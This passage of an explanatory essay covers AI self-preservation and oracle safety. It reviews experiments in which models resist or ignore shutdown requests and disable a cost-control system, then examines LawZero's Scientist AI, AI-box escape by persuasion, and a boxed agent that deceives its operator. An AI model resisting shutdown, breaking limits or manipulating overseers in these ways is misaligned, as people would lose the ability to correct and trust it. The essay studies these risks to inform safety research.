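The final fall is probably real, since two statistical tests supported it. The peak is less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the tasks there. Alparslan and colleagues also limited every response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have run out of space before reaching a decision. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more self-preservation.

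*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for inconsistency instead of asking them about their wishes. Each model received the same test scores for an old system and a slightly better replacement, and answered once in each system's role. A case counted as self-preservation if the model favored keeping the old system when it was in the old system's role, but favored the upgrade when it was in the replacement's role.

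Most of the models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios, with rates ranging from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Two of the models shared a base model, Qwen3-30B. The ordinary version did this in 76.6% of scenarios, while the version trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did so in 33.2%.

Most of that difference between the two larger versions may come from reasoning before answering, rather than from reinforcement learning changing what the model pursues. In the same paper, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, could answer with or without reasoning first. With the same parameters, its rate was 41.6% with reasoning and 85.6% without.

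The test also can't fully distinguish self-preservation from role-playing. A lawyer who argues for whichever client she has would score high, and so would a model that is good at predicting what a system in each role would write.

None of these experiments follows a single model from plain text prediction through reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues compared base models with versions further trained on good and preferred answers, but didn't use reinforcement learning. After that training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary web text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training text also included documents about well-behaved AI. Alparslan and colleagues started from a model already trained as an assistant, so we don't know how much of the behaviour in their early versions came from what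 the base model had learned about AI.

### Frontier models are trained to act

The leading models that companies deploy today are not belief-only systems. Developers start with a text predictor and train it to complete tasks, often by letting it run programs, use tools and see the results. Such a model can take many actions, and its training has rewarded those that led to success over many steps. Experiments on these models show what can happen when developers turn a predictor into an agent, but they can't show what the predictor would have done on its own.

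In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven current models stop when told to. They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request, and let the model decide what to do next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

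The rates were usually higher without the signature check. Qwen's rose to 47.5% on the command-line tasks, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Some of this is reasonable caution, since an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

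But caution doesn't explain every case. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model explained that the task was more important, and in others it mentioned work that was nearly finished. These explanations may not be the real causes, but taken at face value, they suggest an agent that keeps going to finish its job, much more like Omohundro's chess robot than a system that values its own existence.

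*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether agents take such steps because they are useful. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to preserve a long computation before a cost-control system ends it. The agent can save its progress and ask for more time, or break the rules by disabling the system. Across ten models and 1,680 runs, agents took this kind of shortcut 86 times (5.1% of runs). Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases.

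Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agents that success was critical made little difference. A step that a system takes mainly when nothing else will work looks more like a subgoal than a fixed habit, but a model could also have learned from its training text that people under such pressure break rules.

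## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

Developers usually start with a text predictor and train it into an agent. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a very capable predictor that never becomes an agent. It calls the design Scientist AI. Bengio and his co-authors first proposed it, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The most developed version is in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which adds definitions, a theorem and a long list of assumptions.

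*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), treats agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is supposed to have a lot of intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. The overview defines a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A classifier that learns accurate probabilities for cats and dogs has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers arbitrarily give cats double weight.

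### From text to a released answer

Before training, software rewrites the training text in a step called contextualisation. Each resulting record is either a "communication act" or a factual statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, usually with the source and date. A factual statement describes the world itself, and the software uses this form only for direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat therefore becomes a record that the page made this claim, which is true even though the claim is false.

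The predictor learns to explain these records. Suppose a manufacturer says its new solvent is safe. If it would say so 95% of the time when the solvent was safe and 80% of the time when it was not, then starting from even odds, the statement raises the probability that the solvent is safe to only 54%. The same statement from an independent laboratory that would call safe solvents safe 95% of the time and unsafe ones safe 10% of the time would raise the probability to 90%. A model that merely imitated its sources would learn the same sentence from the manufacturer and the laboratory.

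Outside mathematics and science, the data contain very few factual statements, so to explain why someone made a claim, the predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other explanations, such as the manufacturer's financial interest, and the predictor estimates how probable they are. Users can later use the factual form to ask whether the solvent is safe, rather than what an expert would say about it.

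Contextualisation is also meant to stop the predictor from picking up goals from its training text. Tice and colleagues found that the text about AI in base models' training data strongly affected how often the models chose to avoid shutdown. In contextualised data, a story about an AI that resists shutdown is only evidence that somebody wrote such a story. The predictor has to be able to explain the story, but answering a factual question doesn't require continuing it.

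The last component is the scaffold, ordinary code that calls the predictor and controls which answers are released. Its guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the log-odds of harm in the two cases, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70. If the limit on that increase were 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

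The guardrail does choose based on consequences. LawZero accepts this because people write the guardrail's criterion and can inspect it, whereas a goal inside a trained network might be invisible.

### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, so it can meet the third of the four conditions for instrumental subgoals. The design aims to prevent both the predictor and the process that trains it from meeting the second condition, which is ranking outputs by their consequences.

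Bengio and colleagues first state this as an informal rule that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects its released answers would have. The rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes comparing several versions after release and keeping the most accurate, as the outer loop did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Developers may add observations made after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

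Formally, a relabelling is any exchange of possible worlds that preserves all prior probabilities and leaves the past unchanged. For example, suppose someone will toss a fair coin twice after training ends. Two heads and two tails each have a prior probability of 1/4, so exchanging them in every description of the future is a relabelling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling a question never changes its answer, so it must give two heads and two tails the same probability.

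If rain has a 60% chance, no relabelling can exchange rain with dry weather, because their probabilities differ. But we can divide the future into ten equally likely cases, six of them rainy, and shuffle the ten. The shuffle maps "rain" to another set of six cases, and an invariant predictor must give that set 60% if it gives rain 60%.

A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling does not affect how it changes predictors. Suppose training favoured predictors whose answers led people to produce two heads. If we swapped the labels "heads" and "tails", it would have to favour predictors whose answers led to two tails. It would therefore treat a predictor differently from its relabelled counterpart, so it would not be consequence-invariant. The exact posterior meets this condition because relabelling changes neither the prior nor the evidence.

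The condition applies only when the predictor can be asked both questions. The counterpart of "the laboratory buys more chips" might be a set of unrelated futures that no short question describes, in which case the condition doesn't constrain its predictions about chips. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection depends on how many suitable relabellings exist, but they don't analyse the number. They also haven't worked out exactly how the formal condition relates to the informal rule, which is much easier for a developer to check.

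### Steering a random walk

A small example in the paper shows the kind of steering that invariance can prevent. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each move, the predictor announces the probability of a step to the right. If that number is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore a fixed point, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever giving a wrong probability.

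For example, a predictor could keep the marker near 3 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 3, 25% whenever it is to the right, and 50% when it is at 3. In the long run, the marker would spend about 78% of its time on 2, 3 or 4.

Exchanging left and right is a valid relabelling here, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at opposite positions must add up to 100%. The table gives the announced chance of a step to the right under three ways of steering:

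| Position | Towards 3 | Towards 0 | Towards 3 or −3, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Steering towards 3 breaks the rule because the forecasts at −1 and 1 add up to 150%. Steering towards 0 obeys it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that invariance doesn't prevent steering towards a target that is its own mirror image. Invariance under swapping left and right also allows the behaviour in the last column, where the predictor keeps the marker away from 0 without favouring either side.

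More relabellings give more protection. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point. Relabellings can then turn any position into any other, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them.

However, the paper requires only the training process to be invariant, not the trained predictor, because an imperfect network will almost certainly make uneven errors. If the initial networks are also evenly balanced, training must produce predictors that steer towards 3 exactly as often as predictors that steer towards −3. It could still produce either, so LawZero needs a separate argument that dangerous steering is rare.

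### The safety theorem

That argument starts with a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of this event above a set limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities come from the exact posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal may not count.

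Training starts from a random network and involves further random choices, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort them into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band. The theorem states that at every step of training:

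chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band at the start, and training can multiply that share by at most 50, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 20,000.

The proof starts from the definitions of C and R, which imply that the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The overall chance is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C × R. For example, if training lands in one band 70% of the time and in another 30% of the time, and neither band's dangerous share exceeds 1 in 20,000, the overall chance can't exceed 1 in 20,000 either.

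The theorem is true, but almost all the difficulty is in the assumption that C is limited. The formal statement requires only that C is finite. For the bound to be useful, C must be much smaller than 1/R, because the theorem excludes nothing once C × R reaches 1. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C, but the proof never uses it.

Readers who doubt the assumption can use a simpler result that avoids C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system is then safe if the guardrail works well enough with exact probabilities. However, this result gives no guarantee at any particular finite stage of training, and developers will only ever have a predictor from such a stage.

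### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to influence each of them gradually over 100 turns of conversation, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

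The paper calls the 1% illustrative and states that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result is tiny almost entirely because of independence. A network applies what it has learned from one conversation to others, so a single blind spot could cause most of its mistakes. For example, it might fail to recognise harm whenever a user slowly loses touch with friends. If one predictor in a thousand had a blind spot covering all 10,000 turns, the dangerous share would be at least 10^−3.

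An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. Suppose a predictor can err in a million directions, and the harm depends on 100 of them. If errors of a given total size are equally likely to point in any direction, on average one ten-thousandth of their squared size falls in the 100 harmful directions. The paper's formula puts the chance of ten times that share below 10^−304. But real errors don't point equally in all directions, and the authors warn that such a concentration could stop being rare if the harmful directions are among the easiest for a network to err in.

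In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made the rarity argument using the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, a random player has about a 10^−200 chance of winning. But rarity alone isn't enough. AlphaGo overcame odds like these and played superhuman Go because its training rewarded winning. LawZero's case therefore depends on training having no comparable reward for harm, which is the reason for expecting C to be small.

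Without such a reward, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Training responds to features such as the size of a network's errors and how quickly its loss changes, and these might happen to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features predict proxies for danger among networks with similar loss. Finding many dangerous predictors within a band of similar loss would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

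The low-loss bands matter most and are the hardest to test. Hardly any random network has a low loss before training, so nobody can collect a sample of those that do and count the dangerous ones. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter imagined choosing a network's parameters at random until the loss was low, and doubted that anyone would consider this safer than ordinary training. The comment predates the theorem, but it describes the networks that R is about. To have a low loss, these networks must be able to represent plans and deception, since people plan and deceive. Coordinated steering may therefore be much more common among them than among random networks in general.

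### Does accuracy become a goal?

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that an oracle trained by reinforcement learning to stay accurate could seek power. For example, it might lie now so that people later gave it more computing power. He blames the training method rather than accuracy itself, and proposes training only on past data, which predictions can't change. This is a good answer, provided that developers don't make a prediction's consequences matter again by dropping versions whose forecasts disappoint users.

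Bengio and colleagues still let the surrounding system choose to search databases or run programs when this reduces the error on the current question. If a trained component selects these tools, it should be judged by how much they improve the fit to the posterior. Like the forecaster that rented a data centre, that component could then have a reason to get more hardware, so the surrounding system's rules would have to exclude that option or count its harms.

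### Hidden optimisers and hostile hypotheses

An inner optimiser could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that its origin doesn't matter, because to cause harm it would have to make the guardrail underestimate risk repeatedly, and predictors with that pattern of errors are rare at every level of loss. The loss also penalises such errors, because a fixed share of the training weight must go to questions about safety.

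That penalty almost disappears if the optimiser waits for a rare signal, as it does for a language model that schemes only after deployment. The argument then relies almost entirely on such predictors being rare.

The reply is weaker against Christiano's argument, in which intelligent beings inside one of a Bayesian predictor's hypotheses try to influence its users. According to Bengio and colleagues, a posterior that gives substantial weight to a hidden hostile agent will also give a high probability to the harms it would cause, which makes the guardrail more cautious. This works if the hypothesis predicts the harm accurately. In Christiano's argument, the beings control the hypothesis and could make it predict that a harmful answer is safe. The posterior would then be misleading, and because the theorem uses the posterior to measure danger, a predictor that copied the mistake wouldn't count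 as dangerous. The paper's main protection against this is its assumption that the prior and the data are neutral.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

The 2025 proposal was to ask the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Like the answers of a counterfactual oracle, these predictions can become wrong once people read them. In the 2026 design, the predictor instead receives the scaffold's candidate number and predicts what would happen if the scaffold released it. The scaffold then searches for a number that would still be correct after release.

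If it finds several, people must have decided in advance how it will choose among them. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the least certain forecast. That would presumably be 60%, so this neutral rule would make a bank run six times as likely as the 10% forecast would.

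If no forecast would be accurate once released, the paper lets the scaffold release the one that comes closest. This could be harmful in the intensive care unit, where no forecast matches the death rate it leads to. A forecast of 70% is off by 20 percentage points, while any higher forecast triggers the extra care and is off by at least 50. The scaffold would therefore release the 70% forecast, and most of the patients would die without the extra care. The guardrail might not prevent this, because it compares releasing a forecast with releasing nothing, and the patients might not get extra care without a forecast either.

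The rule is at least visible, so a hospital could replace it with one that puts patients first. The method also relies on accurate answers about what would happen after each possible release, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem.

### Knowledge that the predictor might not report

A network may represent information that its answers don't reveal. The problem of getting this information out is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. For example, a model that has learned to predict inspectors' reports might represent a crack in a bridge but still answer "no damage", because an inspector would have missed it.

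Scientist AI addresses this by using ordinary language for both its observations and its hidden explanations. "The bridge is cracked" should mean the same thing whether it appears as a measurement, in someone's claim or as an explanation of several reports. A distorted meaning would fit poorly with paraphrases, translations and related measurements, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage it.

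Bengio claims only a partial solution. With enough data and computing power, a confident answer should be trustworthy, but the system might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. This is tolerable for safety decisions if the guardrail blocks any action when the answer is "unknown". Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so he replaces them with questions about probabilities, which do. For example, it is uncertain whether a bridge will collapse this year, but the statement "given the data, the probability of a collapse is below 1%" is already either true or false.

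When an audience member asked which part of the programme might fail, he said the meaning of these hidden statements might drift. He had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out completely. Knowledge that a network can't express in words would also remain inaccessible, and the 2026 paper relies on the rarity argument to show that the harm such knowledge could do is limited.

### What critics say

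Online criticism has mostly addressed the 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and the 2026 design avoids some of it. One critic doubted that a powerful hypothesis generator would be unaware of its own situation. The 2026 design no longer needs this claim, because its predictor is supposed to model its own effects. The same critic argued that asking about worlds without the AI would fail if several AI systems colluded. The 2026 design has largely replaced that method, although the 2026 paper leaves interactions between several predictors to future work.

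*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality. The 2026 design avoids that task by using natural language, but this makes the meaning of statements harder to guarantee. The essay also warns that training on human text could produce a model that plays a malicious character. Contextualisation, if it works, addresses this danger directly.

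Other objections apply to both versions. The first critic thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems, because a program that grades chess moves is only a classifier until somebody plays the highest-graded move. A defender replied that agents are dangerous because they select outputs to cause certain outcomes, so they would choose different outputs if people planned to respond differently, but an honest oracle's answers don't depend on how people will respond, leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts.

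The defender also described a spectrum of training methods, from training a system on a company's share price, with many actions every second and feedback over several years, to grading a system only on each output. The defender argued that the first method almost guarantees a powerful agent if the system is competent, while the second could produce one only by accident or through unusual training data. The critic agreed about the spectrum and found the direction promising, but expected the safeguards to fail against superhuman systems.

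The spectrum seems right about training, but it doesn't settle what happens when people use the answers. Another commenter imagined asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then installing it. If someone asks which program would earn the most money, an honest answer can be a program that earns money by fraud. The answer helps that person pursue the goal in their question, even though the oracle has no goal of its own.

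*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, so laboratories whose AI can explore will stay ahead. This is too strong as a claim about learning from data. If doctors randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, a system that reads the results can learn the drug's effect without treating anyone. A commenter argued that human language already contains a lot of reliable causal information. The essay's author replied that a system limited to that information would be indexing it, not doing science.

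Somebody still has to choose and run new experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that software built on the predictor could propose the most informative ones, subject to the guardrail. But Fornasiere and colleagues emphasise that Scientist AI has no drive to resolve uncertainty. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and does not look for a test to decide between them.

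### Building an agent on top

Bengio intends to build more than a predictor. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that the same system could select actions. The scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then use those probabilities to choose an action.

This brings back much of what the design removed. The combined system has options, ranks them by their consequences, and can model the effects of its choice. Gathering resources would score well whenever it made success more likely and the guardrail did not classify it as harmful. LawZero hopes that the goal and the safety limits will at least be explicit.

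A powerful search would also exploit the guardrail's mistakes, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. It will almost certainly block a single harmful proposal, but an agent that can test 50,000 varied ones should find about five that pass. Bengio proposes using one network for both the search and the guardrail, training it so that the search avoids areas where the guardrail is unreliable, and rejecting actions when the network's estimate of its own error is too large. The July paper does not cover such agents.

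Its safety argument also leaves out misuse, attacks through misleading questions, and harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't always true in a hospital. It also assumes that the small risks the guardrail allows don't build up. If 100 released answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to more than 99%, even though each increase was within a limit of 0.5.

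LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true for hidden goals, because an exact copy of the posterior would have no goals of its own. But a more accurate predictor can be more useful to a criminal, and the theorem doesn't show that each improvement in accuracy makes danger less likely.

### From theory to a working system

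Much of Scientist AI still has to be built. The July paper states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio described the main experiments as plans. One plan is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, then compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) still described the honest guardrail as something researchers in Montreal were building.

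A cheaper plan is to take an existing language model and continue training it on contextualised data. LawZero would measure whether deceptive behaviour declines during this training. The mathematical guarantee wouldn't apply, because the theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare at the start. But a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up some of their goals.

Measuring how this affects ability is also hard. Bengio reported that most open models his team tried scored worse on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. So a lower score after training on LawZero's data would not necessarily mean that honesty had made the model less capable.

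## An AI confined to a box

LawZero wants to build a predictor that has no reason to do harm. An older idea is to assume that a powerful AI may have such reasons and confine it so that it can't act on them. This raises the questions of whether a boxed AI has any reason to affect the outside world, and whether the box would contain it if it did.

An AI can be harmless either because it has no reason to leave its box or because it cannot get out. The coin program would be harmless on a computer with an open internet connection, because it has no use for the connection. A reward-seeking agent in a perfect box would also be harmless, even if it had a strong reason to leave. Since nobody can be sure of either condition, developers may want both protections. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has given a predictor a hidden reason to leave, and a 20% chance that the box would fail if it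 tried. The chance of an escape is then 2%. If a more capable predictor would escape the same box in 80% of attempts, the chance rises to 8%, even if it is no more likely to have a reason to leave.

A belief-only design can make an AI less likely to try to leave its box, because a system that doesn't rank its answers by their consequences has no reason to escape. The design doesn't make the box more secure. Confinement also doesn't prevent the effects of honest answers, since a published forecast can start a bank run even if the computer that produced it is in a locked room.

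### Answers leave the box

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons for both parts of that conclusion.

One reason an oracle might be safer is that the box limits what it can do. Without a network connection, an AI can't rent a data centre, and without machinery it can't build anything. Another reason is that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they could all accept that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. They would probably disagree about who may ask it questions.

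The danger comes from the answers, which are useful only if they change what people do. An oracle with goals of its own could promise its guards a world without disease, recommend a technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off. The companion paper cites five experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him. The other player would get $10 for refusing, but three of the five let him out. We can't estimate how often trained guards would give in from five games with so little at stake. But the games show that a person can sometimes win by argument alone, and a superintelligence should be better at it.

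Designers can limit how much an oracle may say. Suppose it takes a message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, to win over a guard. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most 1.58 bits per answer, so it would need at least 631 answers. If it gave probabilities to three decimal places, it could convey about 10 bits per answer and would need only 101. Resetting the oracle after each run would also make a long plan harder to carry out. But some kinds of influence take only one answer, as in the fuel forecast example.

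The companion paper also recommends checking a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it can't prepare. If people check 1,000 answers out of a million and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the million are wrong. This is good evidence that the oracle is generally reliable. But if it told a single decisive lie among the million, the check would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Another limitation is that people can check only the answers to questions they could have answered themselves.

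According to the paper, the largest gains are likely to come from work on an oracle's motives, partly because engineers probably already know how to confine an oracle physically. Belief-only designs are an attempt to make such gains.

### Why "have no effect" can't be the goal

A simple way to give an oracle safe motives might be to tell it to affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that no physical computer could do this, because running one moves electrons through its transistors. The gravity of a spinning hard drive can also shift objects outside the room by a few times the width of a neutron. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a disturbance that small can eventually have large effects.

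If the designers give any side effect an infinite penalty, answering a question scores minus infinity, because it moves electrons in the computer. Taking over the laboratory also scores minus infinity, so the goal gives the oracle no reason to prefer one to the other. Making side effects unlikely doesn't help, because any nonzero chance of an infinite penalty is an infinite expected penalty.

A finite penalty that grew with the size of the effect would distinguish between the two options. But the designers would have to define size in a way that counts a stolen laboratory and ignores a displaced neutron. They would also have to exempt the effects of answering as the programmers intended, which are not a category in physics. Yudkowsky argued that stating this goal correctly is a large part of the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle, though he didn't claim that nobody could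 build one.

A belief-only system doesn't need the goal of minimising its effects on the world. It draws power and warms the room like any other computer, but it doesn't choose its answers to make those effects larger or smaller. Telling it to minimise them could even make it more dangerous, because it would then have to rank its outputs by their consequences. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, it might never be certain that it had disturbed nothing, and might seek more resources to make sure.

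### Boxed myopic AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes boxed myopic AI (BoMAI), an agent that explicitly pursues a goal but should have no use for power outside its box. It is related to AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode.

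Suppose an episode has ten steps and each useful answer earns 0.8 points. After three steps, the agent has 2.4 points and can expect to finish with 8. It could instead persuade the operator to leave and start a company that buys it a billion dollars of hardware. Its total for the episode would then stay at 2.4, however well the company did.

This agent has options, ranks them by their consequences and can model its own influence. It lacks the fourth condition for instrumental subgoals, because it receives all the rewards it ranks options by before the door opens and anyone outside can react. The myopic fuel forecaster, by contrast, could still gain by steering the town, because the town reacted before the forecaster received its score. Rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads has a similar effect to sealing the room.

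The design also tolerates unavoidable side effects on the outside world, as long as none of them can come back and change the reward before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues therefore try to limit the information that gets out, rather than eliminate all physical disturbance. They propose a glass room inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. They consider whether someone could track the operator by the neutrinos his body blocks, and dismiss this because a person blocks only about one every few years. If the pressure in either vacuum rose, the system would erase the computer's memory and blow up the installation. They think a large company could afford the installation, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

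### What the theorem assumes

An agent acts on what it believes, so it might still seek power outside the room if it hasn't learned that such power is useless to it. Its experience may not be enough to teach it this. The computer stores the operator's rewards as numbers in its memory. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator typed, or that it is whatever number the memory eventually holds. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both beliefs fit all the evidence. But the second would give the agent a reason to care about what people do to the computer after the door opens.

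The evidence can't distinguish between the two beliefs, so which one the AI favors depends on its prior. Cohen and colleagues give each model of the world a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model can use to predict events during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Suppose such a model needs 1,000 units of memory, while one that also tracks the outside world needs 1,050. If they are otherwise equal, the first starts with about 194 times the weight of the second when β is 0.9, and about 10^15 times when β is 0.5.

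Their safety theorem covers what happens as β approaches zero. The probability then approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a model in which its actions can't affect its reward by way of the outside world. The proof has three parts:

1. The agent's favoured model eventually makes accurate predictions about what follows from its own behaviour.
2. If the memory penalty is severe enough, the agent will probably stop using models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
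3. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that includes a route through the outside world does need more memory, so the agent eventually stops using such models.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results. The agent asks for this help less and less often, and a separate theorem shows that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

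The safety proof depends most on its third part, but there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that did well on ten simulated control tasks and found that those for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. But two tasks of the same size, each described by 24 numbers, used networks with widths of 400 and 1,600, so memory depends on more than task size. They offer the comparison only to show that people can test the assumption.

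Both theorems also assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable". The theorems further assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the safety theorem doesn't specify when the safe period begins. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but their argument for it is informal. A critic of an earlier version, which penalised computing time instead of memory, showed that a model could store ready-made predictions for its first episodes and so avoid the penalty for more episodes than could ever take place. A guarantee that holds only in the limit might therefore never apply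 in practice. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) revises the prior again to also penalise the complexity of a model's internal machinery, but its safety guarantee still applies only in the limit.

### Manipulating the operator

The theorem doesn't protect the operator in the room. The agent's reward depends on the operator's judgement, so it gets the most reward by being convincing. If an honest "the evidence is unclear" would get a reward of 0.6 and a confident falsehood would get 0.9, the agent will choose the falsehood.

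The agent also has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because its rewards end when he leaves. In an online discussion of the design, a critic imagined an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If he does, a truthful answer would make him leave, so the agent would tell him he is fine. The critic later suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode. The agent would then have no reason to delay him, though it would still have a reason to please him.

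Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive the operator. They don't consider this dangerous to the world, so they think people can fix it by trial and error. When a convincing solution turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in to hear a new one, then use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. Cohen and colleagues take threats more seriously, since the agent could demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside. But it could cause that damage only through the operator, who could prevent it by doing nothing after leaving.

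Trial and error is safe only if the errors are harmless. The critic worried that an operator might leave the room with a gripping but false view and spread it to others. This would not benefit the agent, but could be a by-product of winning the operator over. If one in 100 successful manipulations had dangerous after-effects, a team that needed 50 rounds of repairs would have about a 40% chance of encountering at least one such manipulation.

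The reply was that such effects should be rare because nothing in the design selects for them. LawZero defends its predictor with a similar argument, but it seems weaker for the boxed agent, whose reward does select for ideas that one intelligent adult finds irresistible. Other people may find those ideas hard to resist too.

Another critic thought the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator, since manipulation would earn the same reward. Designers could make the operator harder to manipulate, for example by having a second person watch for signs of manipulation and end the episode if they see any. But the critic argued that this would make every other route to reward more attractive, including any flaw in the room. The reply was that a secure room offers no such route. So even for an agent designed to have no interest in the outside world, the disagreement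 still depends on whether the box is secure.

### A predictor in the same room

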